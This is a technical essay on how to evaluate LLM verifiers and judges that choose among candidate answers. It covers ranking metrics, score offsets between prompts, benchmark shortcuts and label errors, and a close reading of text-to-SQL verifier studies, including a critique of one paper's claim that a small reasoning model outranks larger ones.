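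For MRR, the ceiling is also Pass@N, since a batch with a correct candidate can contribute at most 1 and a batch without one contributes 0. The chance level for a problem with $c \geq 1$ correct candidates is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N-c+1} \frac{1}{k}\,\binom{N-k}{c-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{c}$$

To find the MRR expected from a random order, multiply 1 divided by each possible rank by the probability that the first correct candidate has that rank, then add the results. If only one candidate is correct, the expected MRR is 0.75 with two candidates, 0.46 with five and 0.21 with sixteen. An MRR of 0.6 would be worse than guessing with two candidates and very good with sixteen.

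In the batch of five, random choice has an expected hit rate of 0.4 and an expected reciprocal rank of 0.64. The verifier scored 0 and 0.5, worse than chance on both metrics, even though its pairwise accuracy was better than chance. One batch is too little evidence to judge a verifier, but the same pattern can appear across a whole test set if the verifier tends to overrate one kind of wrong answer. It could order most pairs correctly and still rank that wrong answer first.

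Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, propose a rescaling that takes out the effect of the candidates:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{\text{maximum} - \text{chance}}$$

The rescaled score is 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. Hoyt and colleagues work on link prediction, in which a model ranks possible missing facts in a database. One of their models, TuckER, had a higher MRR on a data set with 14 entities than on a far larger one, but after rescaling, its score was higher on the larger one.

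In link prediction, a true answer is always among the candidates, so the maximum score is 1. For a verifier, the maximum should be Pass@N. Suppose a verifier has a Hit@1 of 60% on a test set where Pass@1 is 50% and Pass@N is 65%, and a Hit@1 of 35% on another where they are 10% and 60%. It captures 67% of the possible gain from Pass@1 to Pass@N on the first set and 50% on the second, a difference of 17 points rather than the 25 points between the Hit@1 scores. The 38% for Terminal-Bench is also a share of the possible gain. When Pass@1 and Pass@N are close, one problem more or less changes this share a lot.

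Pairwise accuracy leaves out problems whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect, since they have no pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate to compare. It therefore doesn't measure how often the choice between candidates matters. A verifier can have the same pairwise accuracy on two test sets even though selection could raise accuracy by 50 points on one and by 5 on the other.

### Scores that follow the problem

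A verifier may give high scores to all candidates for a problem that looks easy and low scores to all candidates for one that looks hard. Suppose it gives a correct candidate 0.9 and an incorrect one 0.8 on one problem, and a correct candidate 0.4 and an incorrect one 0.3 on another. It ranks both pairs correctly, so Hit@1 and pairwise accuracy are 100%. But no single threshold separates the correct candidates from the incorrect ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts both candidates for the first problem and rejects both for the second, so macro F1 is 0.5.

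The verifier's score for candidate $y$ on problem $x$ is $r(x,y) + c(x)$, where all candidates for the problem share the offset $c(x)$. Comparing the scores of two candidates for the same problem cancels the offset, but comparing each score with a fixed threshold does not.

Taubenfeld and colleagues give an example of the reverse error, in which metrics are high for a verifier that is useless for selection. A model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and the verifier gives every answer to an easy question a score of 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05. These scores are perfectly calibrated, and macro F1 is 0.95 if half of the questions are easy. But all answers to the same question tie, so the scores can't help to choose among them. The AUC over the whole test set is also 0.95, because most correct answers are to easy questions and most incorrect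 ones are to hard questions. Pairwise accuracy is therefore informative about selection only if both candidates in each pair answer the same problem.

Taubenfeld and colleagues then compared four ways of scoring a model's own answers, using nine models and four sets of reasoning questions. They used the scores to weight a majority vote, and measured how many unweighted votes would be needed for the same accuracy. The best-calibrated score was a written verdict of 0 or 1, with an average calibration error of 0.005 after adjustment. It was also the least useful, since ten votes weighted by it were only as accurate as 11.1 unweighted votes. The probability of writing "1" had a calibration error of 0.030, but ten votes weighted by it were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted votes. Pairwise accuracy was also higher for the probability, at 62.3%, than for the written verdict, at 52.2%. The two scores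 come from nearly the same question, but differ mainly because the written verdict discards the probability behind it.

The paper's formula counts ties as failures, but the 52.2% figure probably gives them half credit. If 52.2% were the strict accuracy of a yes-or-no verdict with the same error rates on every question, its accuracy with half credit for ties would be at least 72%, the best of the four methods.

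An offset can be useful for other purposes. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied reward models, which score replies and are often used to filter training data. They selected the best-scoring 30% of replies from a pool covering 378 prompts, once using raw scores and once after subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score. The subtraction didn't change the ranking within any prompt, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected replies. The new selection was worse for all six of their main models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a five-level helpfulness scale, because the offsets had carried information about which prompts had good replies.

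In a separate experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. The version without this target had higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), but the replies it selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower on average. It is the better choice for picking the best of N candidates, while the version with the target is better for filtering a data set.

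### A judge that correlates well and selects badly

Landesberg measured how much of a judge's apparent quality comes from such offsets. The study uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with five replies to each. Three came from Llama-3.3-70B (two with the same instructions and one with different ones), one came from the larger Llama-405B, and one was deliberately bad. The main analysis leaves out the bad reply and tests whether the judge can find the best of the other four. The judge, GPT-5, scored each reply with a whole number from 0 to 100 and gave no explanation. The data also included a reference score between 0 and 1 for every reply. Landesberg takes these references as given, so any errors in them count against the judge.

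Over all replies, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference, which many teams would accept as a sign that the judge works. The correlation within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average from both scores, was only 0.27. The judge picked the best reply 31.6% of the time, where a random pick would manage about 25%. Landesberg also reports recovery, which applies the rescaling above to average quality instead of Hit@1:

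$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of perfect picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

Recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 18.9% to 23.3%.

Differences between prompts account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference. From these shares one can work out where the overall correlation comes from. The part due to differences within prompts is the within-prompt correlation times the square root of the two remaining shares:

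$$0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.06$$

The other 0.41 reflects agreement about which prompts have good replies. None of that helps to choose between replies to the same prompt.

GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and it gave both replies the same score in 66.5% of pairs from the same prompt. When the scores differed, the better reply got the higher one 67.6% of the time. Pairwise accuracy falls to 55.2% if each tie counts as half correct.

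Recalibrating the scores does not help select a better candidate, because applying any strictly increasing function, such as halving, leaves the same candidate ranked first. Landesberg tested a standard recalibration method on five judges. It raised their overall correlation with the reference by 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points.

The same five judges, on a sample of 500 prompts, show which correlation matters:

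| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation in every row, and Landesberg gives a model in which the two are equal. The model assumes that scores and true quality within a prompt are both normally distributed, with correlation $\rho$ and no ties. A reply whose score is $s$ standard deviations above average then has an expected quality $\rho s$ standard deviations above average. The judge picks the reply with the highest score, so its pick has, on average, $\rho$ times the truly best reply's quality advantage over the average reply. Recovery is therefore $\rho$ for any number of candidates.

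The table also makes the 21% look less typical. GPT-4.1-mini, which is smaller and older than GPT-5, recovered twice as much, and GPT-5.2 recovered more than three times as much. The distinction between the two correlations is valid for any judge, but the size of the shortfall depends heavily on the judge and the data. On 512 mathematics problems, each with 32 candidates labelled correct or incorrect, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. Most of the variation in correctness in that data is between candidates for the same problem, so agreement about differences between problems can inflate the overall correlation less.

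A small pilot most closely resembled ordinary best-of-N selection, with four samples from one generator for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated at 0.70 overall with those of GPT-5.2, the reference judge, but recovery was 2.2%. With so few prompts, the true recovery could be quite different.

### Whether comparison recovers the lost signal

Landesberg tested whether GPT-5 could tell the tied replies apart by having it compare them directly, on the 7,000 pairs described earlier.

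| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement, half credit for ties | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

GPT-5's separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs for which the reference had a preference. When GPT-5 compared the replies in these pairs directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. It could evidently detect differences that its scores did not record. Part of the change may be due to the instructions, because the comparison prompt allowed a tie only if the replies were indistinguishable, while the scoring prompt had no warning against equal scores. About 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad reply, which raises the figures for both methods.

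The evidence on whether pairwise comparisons help pick the best of four replies is mixed. Landesberg first combined the available comparisons for 3,741 prompts by counting wins, and recovery rose from 20.7% with separate scores to 51.3%. But almost none of these prompts had comparisons between all four replies. In a stricter test that used all six pairs for each prompt, comparisons did worse than four separate scores. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from scores. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% from comparisons and 79.8% from scores. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

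The stricter test is hard to interpret. Recovery with GPT-5's separate scores was 79.8% on these 40 prompts, against 21.0% on the full 5,000. Judging by the interval for the full set, chance should move a figure from 40 prompts by about 25 points in either direction, but the difference here is 59 points. The two tests therefore probably differ in something besides the choice of prompts, such as the reference labels. The large gain on matched pairs is a firmer result, though it concerns a choice between two replies.

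The deliberately bad replies show how easily a test set can overstate a judge's ability. When Landesberg added them to the main benchmark, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 was no better at telling the good replies apart. A verifier's test set should contain the kind of candidates the verifier will have to choose between, usually several samples from one generator.

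### Shortcuts and wrong labels

A verifier can also score well on a test set for reasons that have nothing to do with correctness. Mahdavi and colleagues demonstrated this on OPC, a collection of model-written proofs with human grades, which has 292 proofs in its test set. They wrote a rule that never looks at the mathematics:

1. If the problem contains the word "triangle", reject the proof.
2. Otherwise, accept the proof if the text contains "---".
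3. Reject everything else.

The rule was right on 65.07% of the proofs, more often than GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-8B. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate the parts of a proof with a line of dashes. A small neural network reached 75.34%, over five points more than Claude Sonnet 4. Its only input was an embedding of each problem and proof, a list of numbers that summarises a text, from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

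The word "triangle" can't distinguish between candidates for the same problem, because it applies to all of them or to none. Metrics that compare those candidates therefore don't reward that half of the rule. They can still reward the half that relies on dashes, which differ between candidates whenever the candidates come from different generators.

The labels were another difficulty. The human graders of these proofs were right an estimated 90.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, with a majority vote over eight judgements, agreed with them on 87.67%, a difference of about eight proofs. If a verifier is right with probability $a$, the labels are right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, the two agree with probability

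$$aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

A perfect verifier would agree with these labels only 90.4% of the time. If a verifier's errors were independent of the errors in the labels, an agreement of 87.67% would correspond to a true accuracy of nearly 97%. That independence is doubtful, because a subtle gap in a proof can fool both people and models, and in that case the true accuracy is lower. Either way, the set can't distinguish between strong verifiers, and Mahdavi and colleagues stopped using it for that purpose.

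More reliable labels do not remove the shortcuts. Mahdavi and colleagues compared their strict and lenient prompts on 204 competition proofs, which have the most reliable labels of any of their sets because most were either graded by at least two people or officially accepted by the competition. But Gemini wrote most of the correct proofs, so a verifier that recognised Gemini's style would do well on this set too.

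As a further check, Mahdavi and colleagues built a set from problems with a definite final answer. For each problem, two generators supplied equal numbers of solutions with correct and incorrect answers. A program can check the labels, and a verifier that guesses from the problem, the generator's style or both does no better than chance. The labels cover only the final answer, however, so a strict verifier may have good grounds for rejecting a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. The researchers therefore concentrate on precision for this set, because a verifier that accepts a solution with the wrong final answer has certainly made a mistake.

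## What the text-to-SQL studies measured

Text-to-SQL means turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Labels are easy to produce, because a candidate counts as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query that a person wrote. In 2024, Chen and colleagues used the task to find out how accurate a verifier must be to be worth using. A year later, Anjum reused Chen and colleagues' candidates to test whether a small reasoning model could judge better than larger models that answer without reasoning. Both studies used pointwise verifiers. Chen and colleagues write in an appendix that they asked models to "select the better one" of two programs, but each prompt they printed covers only one program.

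### Five candidates per problem

Chen and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B, an open model for code, generate five candidates for each problem. They used 400 problems from the text-to-SQL collection Spider, 300 from Bird, a much harder text-to-SQL collection, and 500 from GSM8K, for which the model wrote Python programs. The verifier received the question and one candidate, without the database's tables, and produced a yes-token score.

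GPT-4-Turbo had the highest pairwise accuracy and Hit@1 on all three sets. On GSM8K, its pairwise accuracy was 93.8% and its Hit@1 was 59.8%. Hit@1 could not have exceeded 64.1% there, because the remaining problems had no correct answer among the five candidates.

| GPT-4-Turbo as verifier | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| Hit@1 | 63.0% | 20.3% | 59.8% |
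| Hit@1 of a verifier near chance | 54.0% | 12.7% | 36.2% |
| Perfect selection | 71.0% | 27.0% | 64.1% |
| Share of the possible gain | 53% | 53% | 85% |

The third row gives the Hit@1 of a CodeLlama model whose pairwise accuracy was within 1.5 points of 50% (the Spider figure comes from Anjum). GPT-4-Turbo ordered pairs equally well on Spider and Bird and captured the same share of the possible gain on both, although its Hit@1 was three times as high on Spider.

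### How accurate a verifier has to be

Chen and colleagues simulated a verifier with access to the reference answer so that they could vary its accuracy directly. For a SQL query, the verifier computed a score $s$ from 0 to 1 based on the overlap between the first five rows of the query's result and the first five rows of the reference result. For a Python program, $s$ was 1 if the program's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The verifier then returned $s$ with probability $\tau$ and $1-s$ otherwise.

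The researchers tried this verifier with three methods. The simplest was best-of-N selection. In iterative correction, the generator revises the top-ranked candidate for up to ten rounds. In tree search, the generator builds a query clause by clause, and the verifier scores trial completions to decide which partial query to extend.

On the SQL problems, $\tau$ had to reach about 0.8 before all three methods beat greedy generation, in which the model writes one answer, always taking the most probable token. Tree search did worse than the other two methods up to 0.8 and began to beat them only at 0.9. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

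The first threshold is high partly because greedy generation is a strong baseline. CodeLlama-13B solved 62.3% of the Spider problems with greedy generation, while a near-chance choice among its sampled candidates was right on about 54%. A verifier therefore has to improve on near-chance selection by about eight points just to match greedy generation.

The meaning of "80% accuracy" depends on the treatment of ties. Take a correct candidate with $s = 1$ and an incorrect one with $s = 0$. The correct one scores higher only if neither score is inverted, which has probability $\tau^2$. If exactly one is inverted, the two candidates tie, with probability $2\tau(1-\tau)$. Half credit for ties gives

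$$\tau^2 + \tau(1-\tau) = \tau$$

At $\tau = 0.8$, strict pairwise accuracy is therefore 64% and half-credit accuracy is 80%. Yes-token scores rarely tie, so 80% is the fairer comparison with a real verifier. The simulation is still an imperfect guide because it assigns errors to candidates at random, whereas a real verifier tends to make the same mistake about every candidate with the same flaw.

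The real verifiers fit the threshold reasonably well. The three that Chen and colleagues used for selection had pairwise accuracies of 58% to 70% on Spider. They returned a correct query on 57.5% to 61.5% of the problems, and all three did worse than greedy generation. When they could also use information from running the queries, their pairwise accuracies rose to between 84% and 90%, and all three did better than greedy generation. Within that higher range, greater pairwise accuracy did not always lead to better selection. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a pairwise accuracy of 90.0% and selected a correct query on 67.0% of the problems, while a fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B had a pairwise accuracy of 88.5% and selected a correct query on 70.3%, close to the 71.0% for perfect selection.

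### Running the candidates

Chen and colleagues decided to run the queries after examining 50 Bird pairs that CodeLlama-13B had ordered wrongly. In 25 of them, the model had given the higher score to a query that did not run. They then gave a score of 0 to any program that failed to run, regardless of the verifier's judgement, and added the program's output to the prompt, limited to the first five rows for SQL.

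| Pairwise accuracy | Program text only | Failed programs scored 0 | Output also in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, Spider | 58.2% | 78.7% | 83.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, Bird | 49.4% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| CodeLlama-13B, GSM8K | 62.2% | 64.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Spider | 67.0% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Bird | 64.3% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, GSM8K | 72.1% | 73.2% | 76.5% |

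On SQL, most of the gain comes from the first change, which requires no model judgement. Anjum applied the same check to the Spider candidates, which raised the four weakest verifiers' average accuracy from 50.4% to 77.1%. If those models were guessing whenever both queries ran, the incorrect query must have failed to run in about 54% of the pairs. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right about two thirds of the time on the remaining pairs. CodeLlama-13B was right little more than half the time on them, so its overall accuracy of 78.7% was barely better than the check plus guessing would give.

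This large gain probably depended on a generator that often wrote broken SQL. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, tested the same signal on 800 Bird questions with queries from GPT-4o-mini. Whether a query ran and returned rows predicted correctness no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.500. The check takes so little compute that there is no reason to drop it, but another 20-point gain is unlikely.

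Executing the candidates can also show which ones are equivalent. Two queries that look different may return the same table, so either both are correct or both are wrong, but a pointwise verifier may still score them differently. In *R³-SQL*, Han, Jeong and colleagues (2026) grouped candidates by result and gave each group one score that also depended on the group's size. Accuracy on Bird's development set was 73.47%, compared with 73.14% when the same verifier scored each query separately, so inconsistent scores had little effect on accuracy.

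A verifier that is shown a query's output can mistake valid values for errors, a risk that the other uses of execution don't carry. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, examined a GPT-4o-mini judge that was given each query with the first ten rows of its result. One column in the database holds an income grade, and its legitimate values include "E" and "z". The judge would reject queries that returned those values on the grounds that only A to D were valid, although the question didn't require excluding them.

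Liu and colleagues measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 234 queries, drawn mostly from those the judge had rejected, kappa was 0.04. Removing the query's result from the prompt raised it to 0.37, but the judge then became too lenient and accepted 60% of the bad queries, up from 14%. For the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, removing the result lowered kappa by about 0.05. Whether showing the result helps therefore seems to depend on the judge, and a team can test this with a few hundred labelled queries.

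### A 1.5-billion-parameter model against larger ones

Anjum compared six verifiers on the 400 Spider problems, using the candidates that CodeLlama-13B had generated. Five gave yes-token scores. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reasoned before giving a verdict. It is a small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. Each cell gives the result from the query text alone, then the result after excluding queries that failed to run.

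| Verifier | Pairwise accuracy | Macro F1 | Hit@1 | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 49.4 → 77.8 | 37.09 → 37.09 | 54.75 → 62.00 | 61.9 → 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 50.9 → 76.3 | 37.09 → 37.09 | 54.50 → 61.75 | 61.4 → 66.1 |
| StableCode-3B | 51.6 → 78.7 | 37.09 → 37.09 | 54.00 → 61.25 | 61.5 → 66.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.9 → 75.8 | 37.09 → 37.09 | 54.00 → 61.50 | 61.3 → 65.9 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.4 → 80.0 | 37.09 → 37.09 | 58.50 → 64.75 | 64.1 → 67.8 |
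| R1-Distill-1.5B | 51.3 → 78.5 | 58.70 → 69.29 | 56.50 → 63.25 | 62.8 → 67.1 |

CodeLlama-13B ranks candidates better than the reasoning model on all three ranking metrics in this table, with and without the check, although the paper is titled *When Reasoning Beats Scale: A 1.5B Reasoning Model Outranks 13B LLMs as Discriminator*. The reasoning model leads only on macro F1. The abstract's figure of up to 87% higher F1 than CodeLlama-7B compares scores of 69.29 and 37.09, both with the check. Without the check, the advantage is 58%.

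### Where the 87% comes from

The five models that scored 37.09 appear to have given the same verdict on every candidate. The macro F1 of a constant verdict is $p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of candidates for which it is right, so a score of 0.3709 gives $p = 0.59$. The test set has 1,221 candidates, and the only whole number that fits is 720, so the verdict would have been right for 720 candidates and wrong for 501.

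The paper does not report which verdict the five models gave, but the check on running queries suggests it was "incorrect". The check sets the score of a failed query to the minimum, which turns any acceptance into a rejection. If the five models had accepted everything, the check would have produced many correct rejections and raised their F1, but their F1 stayed at 37.09. The reasoning model's F1 rose by more than ten points, so F1 does take the check into account. Most likely, the five models never gave "Yes" a probability above the threshold, which was presumably 0.5.

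Earlier results from Chen and colleagues support this reading. Before fine-tuning, their CodeLlama models have the same F1 scores: 37.1 on Spider, 46.7 on Bird and 38.7 on GSM8K. On Bird, the formula implies that the constant verdict was right for 88% of the candidates. That verdict must have been "incorrect", since only 27% of the Bird problems had any correct candidate.

A verifier that flipped a coin for each of the 1,221 candidates would have an expected macro F1 of 49.6, which is 34% higher than CodeLlama-13B's 37.09. Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo on these Spider candidates, and its F1 was 54.9. The 1.5-billion-parameter model without the check had a higher F1, 58.70, even though its pairwise accuracy was 25 points lower than GPT-4-Turbo's.

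The 58.70 is above the coin-flip level, so the reasoning model's verdicts carry some information. But CodeLlama-13B ranks the candidates better, and with a lower threshold it might well have had the higher F1. The check could not help the other models, because they already rejected every query that failed to run. That is why the advantage grew from 58% to 87%.

### What the token limit did to the scores

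The main results come from runs that limited the reasoning model's output to 512 tokens. In those runs, 23.6% of its judgements ended without a verdict, which counted as a rejection. Anjum's appendix has the results for other limits.

| Token limit | Judgements without a verdict | Pairwise accuracy | Macro F1 | Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94.3% | 1.96% | 42.87 | 53.75% |
| 400 | 50.8% | 32.03% | 61.89 | 55.00% |
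| 512 | 23.6% | 51.34% | 58.70 | 56.50% |
| 1,024 | 6.1% | 56.23% | 55.20 | 55.75% |
| 2,048 | 5.9% | 55.99% | 55.28 | 55.50% |

F1 is highest at 400 tokens, where half of the judgements fail, and it falls when the model has enough tokens to finish. The finished judgements probably accept too many candidates, and cutting the model off corrects for that. Incorrect or complicated queries may also take longer to discuss, so running out of tokens could be a sign of a bad query. In either case, some of the F1 advantage comes from the rule for failed judgements. With 1,024 tokens, the advantage over the constant verdict shrinks from 58% to 49%.

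The first row of the table is the most useful because it shows how often selection succeeds with almost no help from the verifier. At 256 tokens, nearly all candidates have the same score, so pairwise accuracy, which gives no credit for ties, is close to zero. Hit@1 is still 53.75%, so an arbitrary choice among the candidates is evidently right that often. Four of the five models that gave yes-token scores had a Hit@1 within one point of that figure.

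Anjum describes a small gain from raising the limit beyond 1,024 tokens, but the figures in the appendix fall from 56.23% to 55.99%, a difference of one pair in the 409-pair test set.

### Differences of eight to ten problems

The Hit@1 results can be counted in problems too. The reasoning model was right on 226 of the 400, CodeLlama-7B on 216 and CodeLlama-13B on 234. The standard error of one such result is

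$$\sqrt{\frac{0.565 \times 0.435}{400}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points, which is as large as the gap of ten problems between the reasoning model and CodeLlama-7B.

Because the verifiers chose among the same candidates, a paired test is more sensitive. McNemar's test uses only the problems on which exactly one of the two was right. A gap of ten problems reaches the usual 5% level only if there are at most about 20 such problems, split 15 to 5. Chen and colleagues ran this test on a gap of the same size, between iterative correction (98 of 300 Bird problems) and tree search (88). Iterative correction solved 25 problems that tree search missed, tree search solved 15 that iterative correction missed, and the p-value was 0.15. Anjum does not report how often the verifiers' choices differed, but two models that rank candidates so differently probably disagreed on more than 20 problems.

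Changing the prompt can have an effect of similar size. Chen and colleagues had earlier tested CodeLlama-7B on the same candidates with a worked example in the prompt, and its Hit@1 was 56.0%. Anjum's prompt had no example, and the model's Hit@1 was 54.0%. The reasoning model's lead over Chen and colleagues' figure is two problems.

Anjum also tested the verifiers on newly generated candidates. Without the check, selection by the reasoning model solved 56.0% of the problems and selection by CodeLlama-13B solved 54.0%, again a difference of eight problems. The abstract reports this as 3.7% higher accuracy, which is the relative difference. With the check, selection by the reasoning model and by both CodeLlama models each solved 58.3%.

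### Bare verdicts and added schema

When Anjum used the reasoning model's bare verdicts instead of its soft scores, the number of correctly ordered pairs fell from 210 to 141 because ties did not count as correct, while Hit@1 rose from 56.5% to 57.5%.

As long as the model outputs the more probable verdict, every "true" has a soft score above 0.5 and every "false" has one below it. Dropping the probabilities therefore cannot reverse the order of two candidates. It can only create ties between candidates with the same verdict. The 69 lost pairs were ties of this kind, which the probabilities had happened to put in the right order. The probabilities must have put other pairs in the wrong order, since selection was no worse without them. On the newly generated candidates, selection with bare verdicts got three fewer problems right out of 400. A builder whose provider returns no token probabilities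 would have lost little here, though the loss might be larger with a stronger verifier.

Adding the schema (the list of the database's tables and columns) to the prompt didn't help the reasoning model either. Pairwise accuracy fell from 56.2% to 53.8%, but Hit@1 rose by two problems. Many more judgements ran out of tokens, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the schema's content from that of a longer prompt.

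Later studies disagree about whether giving a judge the schema helps. Richardson found that adding it barely changed a judge's AUC on Bird (from 0.692 to 0.688), while adding Bird's written hints about the data raised the AUC to 0.724. Liu and colleagues found that removing the schema lowered GPT-5.4-mini's kappa by 0.20. Their database stores true and false as text and data usage in bytes, so nobody could tell from a query alone whether it handles such columns correctly. The schema probably matters most when column names and formats are hard to guess.

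### A weak generator

The reasoning model was much worse at writing queries. With one query per problem, it solved 7.2% of the problems, compared with 11.3% for TinyLlama and 57.8% for StableCode-3B. In one printed example, the task is to list "other details" about students in reverse alphabetical order. The model writes a dozen paragraphs of reasoning and then a query that selects only the students' names, although the table has a column called `other_student_details`.

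Anjum concludes that generating is harder than judging for reasoning models. Comparing 7.2% for generating with a Hit@1 of 56.5% for judging greatly exaggerates the difference, because an arbitrary choice among the candidates scores about 54%. The practical case for the small verifier is also weak, because StableCode-3B solved about 231 problems with a single query each, and selecting among five candidates solved at most 233.

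### Later tests with stronger verifiers

*Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models* (2026) still uses the yes-token score, applying it to a verifier trained for the task. No later study has repeated Anjum's comparison with a stronger reasoning model on the same candidates, but several have tested better pointwise verifiers on related data.

Richardson generated eight queries for each of the 800 Bird questions and had models judge the most common one. The AUC was 0.724 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.770 for GPT-4o and 0.776 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement among the eight queries, which can be measured without a verifier, had an AUC of 0.675. GPT-4o and Claude often erred on different queries, and combining their scores gave an AUC of 0.822. Because the models judged only one query per question, the AUCs compare queries for different questions, and a judge could raise its AUC by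 recognising hard questions. The AUCs are therefore weaker evidence of how well a judge chooses among candidates for one question.

In *Replacing Training with Memory*, Jeong, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured selection itself, using a 32-billion-parameter pointwise verifier fine-tuned for SQL. They compared it with a majority vote over query results, a baseline missing from both older studies. With eight candidates for each of Bird's 1,534 development questions, the verifier was right on 71.45% and the vote on 71.38%, a difference of one question. With 32 candidates, the verifier led by 12 questions. The vote did slightly better on Spider's test set. The verifier's clearest win was on EHRSQL, a set of questions about hospital records, where the scores with 32 candidates were 43.5% for the verifier and 39.6% for the vote.

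In Han and colleagues' experiments on Bird, 81.2% of the questions had a correct query among the 32 candidates. Majority vote selected a correct query for 71.6% of the questions and a trained pointwise verifier did so for 73.1%, so the verifier closed about a sixth of the gap between majority vote and perfect selection.

Errors in Bird's reference queries may account for some of that gap. Liu and colleagues examined the 106 development questions about one financial database and judged 27 of the reference queries to be wrong. An independent annotator agreed on 23. One reference query, for example, returns the youngest client when the question is about the oldest. A verifier loses credit for correctly rejecting a candidate that makes the same mistake. The other databases may have fewer errors, but a one-point lead on Bird is about 15 questions, so a modest number of wrong reference queries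 could create or hide one.

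## Asking the verifier to compare two candidates

None of the text-to-SQL verifiers judged two queries together. A verifier that receives both candidates can check one against the other, but it can also make errors that are impossible when each candidate is scored separately, such as favouring whichever comes first.

### What the prompt can ask for

In the simplest pairwise prompt, the judge chooses A or B. Other prompts allow a tie, such as the one in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which has a third code for ties and also instructs the judge to ignore the order and length of the replies. *CARE* (2026) includes a graded scale from 0 (A is far superior) to 6 (B is far superior) but forbids 3, so the judge has to favor one reply even when the two are very close.

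The prompt can also ask the verifier to rate each candidate, as Singh and colleagues' prompt does on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings of 9 and 8 put A one point ahead, as do ratings of 3 and 2, but the second pair suggests that neither solution works. A verifier asked only to choose would answer "A" both times.

| Form | Possible answers | Shows the size of the difference | Shows whether both look wrong |
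|---|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | A, B | no | no |
| Choice with tie | A, B, tie | no | no |
| Graded choice | "far superior" to "slightly better", either way | roughly | no |
| Two ratings | two numbers | yes | yes |

A judge can state how confident it is as well as which candidate it prefers. Landesberg compared ways of getting this confidence from GPT-5. Asking for the probability that A was better gave an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the probabilities of the answer tokens. However, *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that compare search results, found almost no difference in confidence between right and wrong preferences.

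### Expected ratings instead of written ones

A verifier often gives two candidates the same written rating. Kwok and colleagues avoid these ties by using the probability the verifier assigns to each possible rating. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, the verifier gives candidate A a 5 with probability 0.7 and a 4 with probability 0.3, and gives candidate B the same ratings with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The most probable rating is 5 for both, but the expected ratings are 4.7 for A and 4.6 for B, so A wins.

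Their full score also averages over repetitions and over separate questions about the attempt:

$$E_{c,k} = \sum_{g} \phi(v_g)\,P_{c,k}(v_g), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{E_{1,1} + E_{1,2} + \dots + E_{C,K}}{CK}$$

Here $v_g$ is a rating token, $\phi(v_g)$ is the number it represents, and $P_{c,k}(v_g)$ is its probability when the verifier judges the attempt by criterion $c$ for the $k$th time. The score is the average of the expected ratings $E_{c,k}$ over $C$ criteria and $K$ repetitions. The main experiments use 20 rating levels, three criteria and eight repetitions, so each comparison takes 24 verification calls. The verifier writes its rating of A before its rating of B, so the probabilities for B's rating can also depend on the rating it gave A.

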